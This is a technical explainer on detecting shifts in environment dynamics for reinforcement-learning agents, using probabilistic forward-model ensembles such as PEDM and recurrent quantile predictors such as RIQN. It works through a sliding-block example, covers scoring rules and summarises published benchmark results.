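# Detecting changed environment dynamics with learned probabilistic forward models

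## What a dynamics-shift detector has to decide

A dynamics-shift detector monitors an agent as it acts and raises an alarm when the environment stops responding to the agent's actions as it did in training. The agent may be a robot arm, a vehicle or a simulated figure. Its controller is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize reward. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can you trust your Agent?* that such a controller returns an action for every input, including inputs from conditions unlike anything in its training, and gives no sign that something is wrong. A separate monitor therefore has to provide the warning.

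The setting is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A transition is one such step, consisting of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that follows. A dynamics shift is a change in P(s′ | s, a) after training, so that the same action in the same state leads to possible next states with different probabilities.

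A block sliding along a track will serve as the running example. Its state is its velocity v and the action is a force u. At each step

new velocity = v + 0.1 (u − 0.5v) / m + noise,

where the mass m is 1, the friction coefficient is 0.5, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. At v = 1 and u = 1 the best prediction is 1.05. Neither mass nor friction is part of the state, and no sensor reports them. If one of them changes, the only trace is in how the velocity responds to the force.

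The detector detects that trace with a forward model, a learned model that predicts the next state, or a distribution over it, from the current state and action. It compares each prediction with the state that actually follows and computes a score, which is higher when the prediction is worse. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) sets up the problem in what has become the standard way. The policy stays fixed. The detector learns only from clean runs, meaning episodes under the training dynamics, and additional clean runs are used to set the alarm threshold. The score for a step may use only information available up to and including the state that step produces. The recorded action is the one the policy commanded, so a motor that delivers half the force appears in the detector's data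 as a change in the environment.

Fitting excludes altered runs, in which something has changed. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that normal data are easy to collect, while anomalous data are scarce, hard to collect and often impossible to get. They also assume that no reward signal is available after deployment, which rules out the simplest alarm, a drop in reward. Such drops can be large. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) changed the engine power of a simulated spacecraft mid-flight, and the average reward of a policy trained to land it fell from 213.5 to 81.0.

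Freezing the policy is important for the detector as well as the agent. The policy determines which states the agent visits. If it kept learning, it could lead the agent to new states and raise the detector's scores even though the environment had not changed.

### Four causes of a surprising transition

Suppose the block's next velocity reading is 0.05 lower than predicted. At least four different events can cause this difference. The last column of the table assumes that the force stays at 1.

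| Cause | What happened | Prediction | Reading | Errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed dynamics | Friction coefficient rose from 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Stay near −0.05 |
| Faulty sensor | Speed sensor began to read 0.05 too low | 1.05 | 1.00 | Shrink to about −0.0025 |
| Sparse coverage | Nothing, but the model had no training data near v = 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | Persist while the block stays in that region |
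| Chance | The noise came out at −0.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Centre on zero again |

The cause is uncertain even within the first row, because a motor that delivers half the commanded force gives 1.00 at this velocity, just as doubled friction does. The two causes can be distinguished at other velocities. For example, when the block is at rest, friction has no effect but the weak motor still does. A dynamics shift is therefore detectable only in states where the altered quantity affects the outcome.

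The sensor error nearly vanishes after one step because the low reading then enters the prediction too, and the two offsets almost cancel. Other sensor faults cause lasting errors, so how long an error lasts does not reliably distinguish a bad sensor from changed dynamics. For example, if the speed sensor sticks at zero while the force stays at 1, the model predicts 0.1 at every step, the sensor reports 0, and the error never goes away. Sensor faults also affect the agent's behavior, since the policy acts on the false readings and may steer the agent into states it never visited in training.

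Coverage is sparse where the forward model had little or no training data for a region of states and actions. Mittag and colleagues list three other reasons a model can be wrong about an unchanged environment: a state and action can have several distinct outcomes, the model can have too little capacity, and the consequences of some actions are hard to learn. Errors with these three causes also occur in clean runs, so clean data held back from fitting will expose them and the threshold can allow for them. Errors from sparse coverage are harder to allow for, because clean runs contain few examples from the regions where they occur. However, Mittag and colleagues also note that every transition can be perfectly predictable even when the agent has never met the states and actions involved.

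The remaining explanation is chance. Even with a perfect model of the block, about one clean step in 80 has an error of 0.05 or more in either direction.

These cases involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data does not remove. The block's noise is aleatoric, so no model can reduce the standard deviation of its prediction error below 0.02. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data is added. If an engineer knows the form of the block's equation but not its friction coefficient, one transition at v = 1 gives an estimate of the coefficient with a standard error of 0.2. A hundred such transitions reduce this to 0.02, and ten thousand to 0.002. If a neural network must also learn the form of the equation, more data does not guarantee a similar improvement at velocities missing from that data.

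A dynamics shift is distinct from both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. After the environment changes, a model can still have ample data, and very little epistemic uncertainty, about dynamics that no longer apply.

### Which surprises should count

Researchers disagree about which of these events a detector should report. The umbrella term, out-of-distribution detection, means noticing data unlike the training data, but in reinforcement learning it has covered quite different things. Danesh and Fern narrowed it to changes in the dynamics of a process over time, but their benchmark mixes sensor-injected anomalies, which corrupt the observations, with dynamics-injected ones, which alter physical parameters of the simulator. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) defined the out-of-distribution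 condition as a severe perturbation of the Markov decision process and built a detector, PEDM, from an ensemble of probabilistic forward models.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this definition leaves no name for anomalies that affect only what the agent observes. They call those sensory anomalies and call changes to the transition function semantic ones. Both occur at once when a self-driving car enters a hailstorm, their example, because ice obscures the cameras and makes the road slippery. A detector that reports only that something is wrong is enough for the car, but a mechanic, or a fallback controller that has to decide whether to trust the cameras, also needs to know whether the observations, the dynamics or both have changed.

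The word "severe" causes more practical trouble. If friction goes from 0.5 to 0.51, the transition probabilities change, which counts as a dynamics shift by the definition used here. But a monitor that halted the block for such a small change would be a nuisance, and Haider and colleagues (2024) argue that a safety monitor should not intervene when the change is slight and the policy can still do its job. Severity is better left out of the definition, because whether a shift exists, whether it is large enough to detect and whether it endangers anything are separate questions. Müller and colleagues warn against treating every anomaly as dangerous, but add that nobody can judge the danger of an anomaly that has not been detected.

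*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction most useful for the block's third row. It separates state-based out-of-distribution execution, where the agent reaches a state it met too rarely in training, from environment-based execution, where the states and actions are the same as before but the transition function differs from the one in training. Only environment-based execution is a dynamics shift. Engineers can find gaps in coverage before deployment by examining the training data, but they can't detect a later change in friction that way.

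Prashant and colleagues' state-based category also includes states where the outcome is highly random and the choice of action hardly affects it. To catch these, their formal condition compares the actual next state with the one expected under the training dynamics, and calls the transition out-of-distribution if the probability of a mismatch exceeds a set tolerance. Read literally, that condition would flag nearly everything in a continuous environment, since the block's next velocity never equals exactly 1.05. Their working detector instead applies a threshold to a reconstruction error. The broad category makes sense for detecting when a policy is unreliable, but if the goal is to detect a change in the environment, an alarm in a noisy but unchanged state is a false alarm.

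They also maintain that earlier detectors based on transition models, including PEDM, do not recognise state-based cases. This is true in the sense that a plain prediction error does not show whether it comes from a lack of data. But the error can still rise in regions with little data, and where it does, the detector wrongly reports sparse coverage as a shift.

### The origin in fault detection

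Control engineers worked on the same problem long before anyone applied neural networks to it. Their standard tool was the Kalman filter, which tracks the state of a linear system from noisy measurements and predicts each measurement before it arrives. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the residual or, for a Kalman filter, the innovation. Mehra and Peschon (1971), in *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems*, proposed finding faults by testing these innovations statistically. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) listed such tests among the established methods.

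*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes a filter designed on the assumption that no change has occurred or will occur. As long as that holds and the model is right, the innovations (the filter's one-step prediction errors) have mean zero, a known covariance and no correlation from one step to the next. A detector can test each of these properties. A chi-squared test squares the error and divides by its expected variance. For the block's error of −0.05 this gives (0.05/0.02)² = 6.25, which exceeds the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate but not for a 1 per cent rate. A whiteness test looks for correlation across steps. A single error of −0.05 proves little, but ten errors in a row below zero would occur by chance only once in 1,024 such sequences.

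Engineers in this field knew that their models were imperfect, and Willsky notes that inaccuracy in the filter acts like extra noise, making a real change harder to detect. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, still describe an inherent trade-off between sensitivity to faults and robustness to disturbances and modelling errors. They also separate fault detection, which establishes that something has happened, from fault isolation, which establishes what happened and where. By that division, a forward model's score serves to detect a change, but telling apart the four rows of the table requires isolation.

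A detector with a learned forward model still uses the residual, but some of the theory behind it no longer applies. A Kalman filter computes the expected size of its errors from equations and noise levels that the engineer supplies. A neural network has to learn both the prediction and its error bar from data, and the accuracy of both can vary across regions of the state space.

### How to measure a detector

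Three measurements recur in this literature. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean steps, or of clean episodes, that trigger an alarm. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a change and the first alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues count the full episode length as the delay when no alarm comes, so their average delays mix slow detections with missed changes.

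In the block example, these measurements can diverge widely. Suppose the score is the absolute prediction error under a perfect model of the clean dynamics, and friction doubles as the block passes v = 1 with the force held at 1. The velocity then hovers around 1 and the prediction errors around −0.05, giving a high AUROC of about 0.93. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, the first alarm after the change takes two steps on average, and only 1.2 per cent of clean steps trigger an alarm. Over a clean episode of 200 steps, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a threshold of about 0.081, which increases the average delay to roughly 17 steps.

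A false-alarm rate means little without its unit, and a high AUROC does not by itself show that a usable threshold exists. The AUROC also depends on which steps count as clean. Danesh and Fern start the change at a random moment within a run, label the steps before and after it, and average the results over runs. In their 2024 experiments, Haider and colleagues take the clean steps from separate, unaltered episodes.

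Building a detector then proceeds in a fixed order:

1. Fit the forward model on clean runs.
2. Turn each new transition into a score.
3. Set the threshold on a calibration set, which is clean data held back from the fitting.
4. Check whether the transitions behind an alarm lie in a region of sparse coverage.
5. Test the whole detector on clean and altered runs that played no part in the earlier steps.

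## Fitting a one-step forward model and scoring transitions

To collect clean runs, engineers only need to run the frozen policy and record each state, action and next state. In their 2024 experiments with a simulated robot arm, Haider and colleagues recorded 100 clean episodes and used them to train every detector they compared.

Such runs cover a narrow range, because a well-trained policy keeps returning to the same states. Suppose the block's policy sets the force to u = 1.5 − v, which holds the velocity near 1, and every episode starts near that velocity. Noise gives the velocity a standard deviation of 0.038, so nearly all the data lie between 0.89 and 1.11. If the friction coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the block slows to 0.75 under the same policy, and on average it leaves the range of the data on the third step after the change. A dynamics shift can therefore move the agent into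 states that the data barely cover. At 0.75, a perfect model of the old dynamics would predict 0.7875 on every step, which is too high by almost two standard deviations of the one-step noise. A network trained only on velocities near 1 could predict anything there, including 0.75, in which case the score would drop back to normal while the friction coefficient was still 1.0.

Engineers can reduce this problem by collecting wider data, either by starting episodes from unusual states or by disturbing the policy's actions. For a policy like the block's, which always chooses the same force at the same velocity, varied starting states have fewer drawbacks. A block that starts from rest passes through a velocity of 0.75 with a force of 0.75, the same combination that doubled friction later produces. Random forces cover many more combinations, but the policy would never choose most of them, the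 network has to use capacity to learn them, and they can damage a real machine. Wider data belong only in the fitting set. The calibration set should consist of ordinary runs, because errors from states that the policy rarely visits would raise the threshold and hide real changes.

In runs of a deterministic policy, the action is redundant given the state. The block's velocity determines the force, so a model that ignores the force and predicts a change in velocity of 0.15 − 0.15v fits the clean runs as well as the true equation does, and predicts equally well as long as the frozen policy stays in control. This may help explain why Mittag and colleagues gained only 0.010 in AUROC by giving their models the action as well as the state. The action should still be included in the input, because it is no longer redundant when the policy adds random variation or uses information missing from the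 state.

The data should be split by episode, rather than by transition, into a fitting set, a validation set used to decide when to stop training, and a calibration set. Neighbouring steps of an episode are so similar that a random split of transitions would leave near-copies of the held-out data in the fitting set. The held-out errors would then underestimate the errors on new episodes, so the threshold would be too low and new clean episodes would set off too many alarms.

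### Predicting a mean and a variance

The network should predict the increment, Δs = s′ − s, which the detector adds to the current state to predict the next one. If the network predicted the block's next velocity of 1.05 directly, a 1 per cent error would be about 0.01, half the standard deviation of the noise. A 1 per cent error in the increment of 0.05 is only 0.0005.

For each dimension j of the state, the network outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ², both of which depend on the current state and action. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, averaged over the fitting data:

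loss = ½ Σⱼ [ (Δsⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² + ln σⱼ² + ln 2π ]

This is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network assigned to the observed increment, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The squared-error term penalizes a small variance when the prediction is wrong, and ln σⱼ² penalizes a large variance when the prediction is right. The best compromise is to set the variance to the average squared error on similar inputs.

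The learned variance therefore includes the network's remaining error as well as the environment's noise. If a network is so small that it can only match the block's equation to within 0.03, it will learn a standard deviation of about 0.036 instead of 0.02, and an error of 0.05 will look ordinary. Overfitting has the opposite effect, because a network that has memorised part of its data learns a variance that is too small for new data.

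Held-out clean episodes reveal both problems in the variance. Each squared error divided by its predicted variance should average about 1 over these episodes. If the average is 4, the predicted standard deviations are half what they should be, and an error of 0.05 adds 12.5 nats instead of 3.125. Multiplying every predicted variance by 4 corrects the average, but the variance may still be too large in some regions and too small in others.

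Networks of this kind usually output a separate variance for each dimension, which ignores correlations between the errors. In a robot joint, for instance, a random push raises both position and velocity. Suppose the two errors have a correlation of 0.9 and each is one standard deviation in size. The sum of their squared standardised values is 2, whatever their signs. Taking the correlation into account gives 1.05 if both errors have the same sign and 20 if they have opposite signs. Errors with opposite signs break the usual pattern, so they are much stronger evidence of a change.

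Mittag and colleagues keep the correlations more simply. They train a two-layer network to predict only the increment, then estimate one covariance matrix from its errors on clean data. They use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one so that its inverse stays stable, but a single matrix cannot represent noise that varies between states. Autoregressive models can represent correlations that vary between states because they predict one dimension at a time and feed each result into the next prediction, but they need several passes to predict one transition.

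### From one network to an ensemble

A single network's predicted variance doesn't reliably show where training data were lacking, because the variance is extrapolated there, just like the mean. The usual remedy is to train several networks, each with different random starting weights and its own bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample is drawn at random with replacement from the original data and has the same size, so it contains about 63 per cent of the distinct items. Drawing whole episodes instead of single transitions makes the samples, and so the networks, differ more. Training makes the networks' predictions similar where data are plentiful, but they can differ elsewhere.

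The ensemble's prediction is a mixture, the plain average of the M members' Gaussian distributions. In each dimension its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, called the ensemble disagreement, is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. If five members predict block velocities of 1.03, 1.04, 1.05, 1.06 and 1.07, each with a variance of 0.0004, the disagreement adds 0.0002 to the total variance. Disagreement is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty because networks with the same design and overlapping training data can all make the same mistake in a region that none of their data covers.

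This design comes from research on planning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) traces its use in detection to PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a control method that Chua and colleagues published in 2018. To compare plans, PETS starts a set of simulated particles at the current state, draws each particle's next state from an ensemble member's predicted distribution, and repeats this over several steps. The particles spread out where the environment is noisy or the ensemble members disagree, so their spread indicates how uncertain a plan's outcome is. A detector needs to predict only one step, because it can check the prediction against the real next state, which arrives immediately.

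### Scores from the same ensemble

An ensemble of this kind can supply several scores, which differ in what they ignore. Suppose five members have each learned a noise standard deviation of 0.02, and at v = 1 and u = 1 they all predict 1.05. Friction has doubled and the observed velocity is 1.00. The error is 2.5 standard deviations. The negative log-likelihood is 0.13 nats, compared with −2.99 for a perfect hit, so the error costs 2.5² / 2 = 3.125 nats. (The value for a perfect hit is negative because the density of a narrow distribution can exceed 1.)

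The table compares this step with three clean ones. In the noisier state, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which all members have learned. They all predict 1.05, and the reading is 1.00. In the sparsely covered region, the members predict 1.02, 1.06, 1.10, 1.14 and 1.18, and the reading is 1.05. The smallest sampled error is the distance from the reading to the nearest of 100 simulated next velocities, 20 from each member. This error varies with each set of samples, so the table gives the median.

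| Score | Clean, perfect hit | Friction doubled | Clean, noisier state | Clean, sparse coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the mean prediction | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Squared error divided by noise variance | 0 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Negative log-likelihood under the mixture | −2.99 | 0.13 | −1.26 | −1.61 |
| Smallest sampled error | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
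| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 |

Squared error gives the changed environment the same score as the noisier state and the sparsely covered region. It ignores how much noise is normal, how errors are correlated and how much data the model had. It also depends on units, so a dimension of the state measured in millimetres will usually dominate one measured in metres.

Standardising the error makes it unitless and accounts for the noise. With several dimensions the score is eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e, where e is the vector of errors and Σ is their covariance matrix. In one dimension this is the quantity used in the chi-squared test on a Kalman filter's innovations. If the predicted covariance is right, clean scores have the same distribution in every state, so a single threshold gives the same false-alarm rate everywhere. But if Σ includes only the noise, the score leaves out disagreement, and the sparsely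 covered region gets a score of 6.25, the same as doubled friction.

The mixture likelihood uses both the noise and the disagreement between members. In the sparsely covered region, one member's prediction of 1.06 was close to the reading, so the score there stays well below the one for doubled friction. The same effect can hide a real shift in a region where the members disagree. The ln σ² term also biases scores upward in noisier states. An exact prediction in the noisier state scores −1.38, as high as an error of 1.8 standard deviations in the quiet one. With a single threshold, noisy states will therefore produce a disproportionate number of false alarms.

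The smallest sampled error ranks the four steps in the same order as the likelihood because the nearest sample is likely to be closer when the mixture places more density near the reading. In one dimension, with many samples, the median distance is inversely proportional to the density. Doubled friction gives a distance about 23 times that of a perfect hit, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is again about 3.125. But the estimate is noisy, and if the detector scored the same transition repeatedly with fresh samples, the logarithm of the distance would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats. The number of samples needed for one to land near the reading also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. When the formula for the density is available, calculating the likelihood directly takes less computation and is more precise.

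Doubled friction gets a disagreement score of zero. In their benchmark, Mittag and colleagues calculate disagreement as the average squared distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's mean prediction. The formula does not include the observed next state. They write that ensembles often disagree more under shifted dynamics, but this can only happen indirectly, when the shift carries the agent to unfamiliar states or actions. The block's policy from the start of this section would cause this as the velocity fell towards 0.75.

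Disagreement is more useful when no outcome is available to check. PETS, for example, compares plans before the agent carries them out. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions in the environment. Lu, Ball and colleagues explain that offline methods typically use the model's uncertainty to penalise rewards where data are insufficient. A dynamics-shift detector observes the outcome, so disagreement is better used alongside an error score than in place of one. Of the error scores, the standardised error is the easiest to interpret and to check on clean data.

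### PEDM

The best-known detector of this type is PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) describes an ensemble in which each network takes the current state and action and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over the next state. The networks start from different weights and train on different bootstrap samples. At each step, every network draws K possible next states, which the paper calls particles, as in PETS. The detector compares these particles with the observed state and combines the results into one score.

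Accounts of that last stage differ. In Chobanov's description, the detector averages the squared errors of each network's particles and then combines these averages across networks. Haider and colleagues found that taking the minimum was the best way to combine them. The version in OOD-RL-Bench takes the smallest squared error over all particles from all networks.

The difference matters in noisy environments. Apart from sampling noise, the average squared error of a network's particles equals the squared error of its mean plus its predicted variance. For the block, this gives 0.0029 after friction doubles and 0.0004 when the predicted mean is exactly right. In the state where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, however, an exactly right mean gives 0.01, so an ordinary clean step there would score more than three times as high as the change in friction. Taking the minimum over all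 particles avoids this but makes the score noisier. Chobanov notes that the work on PEDM covered only deterministic environments, where the problem would hardly show.

Haider and colleagues considered several rules for setting the threshold, including the mean and the maximum score on validation data. The mean is far too low for a long-running monitor because many clean steps exceed it. Mittag and colleagues use the maximum and call it conservative.

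Nasvytis and colleagues summarise the original evaluation of PEDM, which had two parts. Haider and colleagues tested detection of anomalies in the observations using Danesh and Fern's environments. To test detection of changed dynamics, they altered four standard simulations: Cartpole (a cart that balances a pole), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner in a vertical plane), Reacher (a two-joint arm that reaches for a target) and Pusher (an arm that pushes an object). For example, they changed gravity or multiplied the velocity of the agent's body parts by a constant. The baselines included RIQN, Danesh and Fern's recurrent prediction model. PEDM and RIQN tied for first place in Danesh and Fern's environments. PEDM had the highest AUROC in almost all the environments with changed dynamics, where RIQN did significantly worse.

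Nasvytis and colleagues also implemented PEDM themselves and ran it on five of Haider and colleagues' perturbations, each at a minor and a severe level. They obtained these AUROC values:

| Perturbation | Cartpole, minor | Cartpole, severe | Reacher, minor | Reacher, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions multiplied by a factor | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Noise added to actions | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
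| Constant offset added to actions | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Body mass multiplied by a factor | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| External force | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

PEDM detected severe perturbations much better than minor ones, with average AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.65. The exception is Reacher's body mass, where the severe change has a lower AUROC than the minor one. Mittag and colleagues warn that increasing a perturbation's setting does not always increase its effect. One possible reason in this case is that an arm resting at its target hardly accelerates, so its mass has little influence on what happens next.

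PEDM has since lost its lead. Nasvytis and colleagues called it the state of the art in 2024, but on these same tests their own detector, which extracts statistical features from a window of recent observations, beat it on nine of the ten minor perturbations and lost on nine of the ten severe ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses no forward model, only the mean of a short window and the similarity of its latest value to the earlier ones, and reports results that match or surpass those of contemporary detectors on standard tests. In the 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, a pair of small networks with calibrated likelihoods beat PEDM and scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM. They now recommend using only the forward network. PEDM remains a useful baseline, but there is little reason to copy its sampling in a new detector.

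Some of its limits also apply to simpler one-step Gaussian models. Chobanov objects that the next state may not follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a loose bumper sends the block back at −0.5 half the time and otherwise lets it through at 0.5. A Gaussian fitted to these outcomes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both normal outcomes are one standard deviation from the mean, while a block that stops dead, which never happened in training, gets the best possible score. An ensemble does not help, because all its members learn much the same Gaussian. Prashant and colleagues instead use a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a transition into a short code and reconstructs it. This network does not have to assume that the distribution has a single peak. But Mittag and colleagues point out that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct abnormal inputs well too.

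Chobanov also objects that PEDM has no memory. It predicts from the current state and action alone, so it is unlikely to work when the observations leave out part of the state. If the observations included only the block's position, even the best one-step model could not accurately predict how far the block would move next, because a single observation would not include its velocity.

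## Conditioning on history with recurrent quantile predictors

Even if the block's only sensor measures position, dividing the difference between two successive readings by the step length, 0.1, gives the block's velocity. A forward model that receives past observations as well as the current one can recover missing parts of the state in this way. Two readings are rarely enough in practice, because the subtraction and division multiply the sensor's random error by about 14. A longer history lets the model average out some of that error.

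History also helps when the policy has memory, because such a policy can respond to the same observation with different actions depending on what came before. A model that does not receive the action then needs the earlier observations to predict what the agent will do.

Slow drifts are hard to detect because no single step looks unusual. Suppose the force stays at 1 and the speed sensor's reading rises by 0.001 per step. A one-step prediction is off by about 0.001, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, because it starts from a reading that already contains most of the drift. A 20-step prediction made just as the drift begins is off by 0.02. The noise accumulated over those steps has a standard deviation of 0.06, so the error is a third of a standard deviation, which is still small but nearly seven times as large relative to the noise.

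Danesh and Fern designed their detector, RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), for such cases. It combines a memory of past observations with a way of learning distributions that need not be Gaussian.

### Learning a distribution from its quantiles

The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value below which a fraction τ of the outcomes fall. At v = 1 and u = 1, the block's next velocity has a median of 1.05 and a 0.9-quantile of 1.076. Quantile regression learns such a value q by minimising an asymmetric loss. If δ = y − q is the outcome minus the prediction,

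loss = τ δ when δ ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) |δ| when δ < 0.

For τ = 0.9, the loss for a prediction that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. A small increase in q reduces the loss at rate τ for every outcome above q and increases it at rate 1 − τ for every outcome below q. The two effects balance when a fraction τ of the outcomes lies below q, which means q is the τ-quantile.

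*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) made τ an input to the network. Training draws τ at random between 0 and 1, so a single network learns the whole curve of quantiles. Giving the trained network a random τ produces a sample from the learned distribution. The paper used this method to predict the distribution of an agent's future reward in Atari games, and Danesh and Fern adapted it to predict observations. The method can represent both outcomes of the loose bumper. The network outputs −0.5 for τ below one half and 0.5 above it, so almost no samples land near 0.

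Dabney and colleagues smooth the loss near zero. When |δ| is at most a constant κ, they replace |δ| with δ²/(2κ), and beyond that with |δ| − κ/2. κ has to be small compared with the noise. If κ were 1, all the block's errors would fall in the squared part, and the minimum for τ = 0.9 would lie 0.86 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.28. The learned distribution would be too narrow, so ordinary noise would look unusual. Rescaling the observations or choosing a smaller κ prevents this.

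### How RIQN looks ahead

Danesh and Fern train a separate network for each feature of the observation, such as one joint angle. Each network contains a gated recurrent unit, a layer that carries a summary of the past from step to step. The networks take earlier observations as input, but not actions. Leaving out the actions may delay detection, since Mittag and colleagues found that including the action shortened their detector's delay by 6 steps. Separate networks also sample each feature independently, which loses correlations between features within a step.

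RIQN predicts Δ steps ahead by sampling the next observation, adding it to the history, and repeating this until it reaches step Δ. Danesh and Fern run this procedure eight times with each of five models, which gives 40 samples. The score is the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences over all features) between each sample and the actual observation, averaged over the samples. In a second version, called mean sampling, the model draws several samples at each intermediate step and adds only their average to the history.

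When a network's predictions are fed back into it, an early mistake can lead it into conditions it never met in training, because it trained on true earlier values. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described this problem for generated text. In scheduled sampling, the network randomly receives either the true previous value or its own prediction at each training step. The probability of the true value starts high and falls as training proceeds. On an image-captioning test, this raised a measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that always received its own outputs during training scored 11.2.

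Danesh and Fern trained RIQN with scheduled sampling, which is risky for a probabilistic detector. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that the true distribution does not minimise the scheduled sampling objective. As the share of true inputs approaches zero, the best solution is a network that ignores the preceding values and predicts only from the position in the sequence. For the block under its policy u = 1.5 − v, such a network would learn the spread of velocities over whole runs, 0.038, instead of the one-step noise of 0.02. The error from doubled friction would then be 1.3 standard deviations instead of 2.5. A detector that predicts only one step ahead always has the true previous observation, so it can be trained without scheduled sampling.

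### The 2021 experiments

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN in seven simulated environments. Three were classic control problems: Acrobot (a two-link pendulum), Cartpole and LunarLander. The other four simulated walking or running robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. In each environment, they recorded 10,000 clean runs of a trained policy and, for each type of anomaly, 1,000 runs in which the anomaly lasted to the end.

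Four of the eight anomaly types were sensor faults: added noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The other four changed the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or engine power. Danesh and Fern kept the anomalies mild enough that the policy did not fail soon after an anomaly began, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm should come before it. Sensor faults affected at most a fifth of the features, and gravity in the four robot environments rose from 9.8 to at most 10.5.

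These were RIQN's results at a horizon of one step, averaged over the four types in each group:

| Environment | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, changed dynamics | Delay in steps, changed dynamics | False alarms, share of clean steps, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 9% |
| Cartpole | 0.98 | 0.84 | 3.6 | 16% |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.78 | 2.6 | 7% |
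| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.84 | 5.2 | 12% |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.87 | 4.4 | 11% |

Changed dynamics were harder to detect than sensor faults in every environment except Walker2D. In all seven environments, RIQN still had a higher AUROC on changed dynamics than a recurrent network that does not predict a distribution, by 0.05 on average.

The short delays are less impressive given how often the detector raised false alarms. Danesh and Fern turned scores into alarms with a cumulative-sum test, which adds up the amounts by which scores exceed an allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. About one in ten clean steps triggered an alarm. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would also signal a change after ten steps on average. Danesh and Fern call these false-alarm rates too high for practical use and want them cut by orders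 of magnitude.

Using five models instead of one raised the AUROC in every environment, by 0.075 in Acrobot (from 0.815 to 0.890) and by 0.028 to 0.070 in the others. Danesh and Fern attribute the gain to the ensemble's handling of epistemic uncertainty, but they did not measure how well the ensemble captured that uncertainty. The gain could also come from averaging out the separate networks' random errors.

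In a test of memory, replacing the recurrent layer with a fixed window of recent observations lowered the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.783 in Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 in Ant. Both versions received some history, so the experiment shows that recurrence outperformed that particular window but doesn't test whether history is better than none. Acrobot's observations already include its joint velocities, so the advantage of recurrence there is unlikely to come from inferring them.

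Small differences in these results deserve little weight. At a horizon of one step, ordinary sampling and mean sampling should be the same procedure, because there is no intermediate prediction to feed back. Yet their reported AUROCs differ by up to 0.07 on changed dynamics, and on Walker2D's sensor faults mean sampling reached 0.97 while ordinary sampling reached 0.74. Either the two versions differed in a way the paper doesn't describe, or results varied that much between training runs. The odd Walker2D figure may therefore reflect an unlucky run more than any property of the environment.

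Danesh and Fern also compared horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps, which gave similar AUROCs overall. Longer horizons made sensor drift easier to detect but made stuck sensors harder to detect. One step was slightly better for changed dynamics. Danesh and Fern suggest that the changes may have acted too suddenly for a longer horizon to matter, or that their models could not use one effectively.

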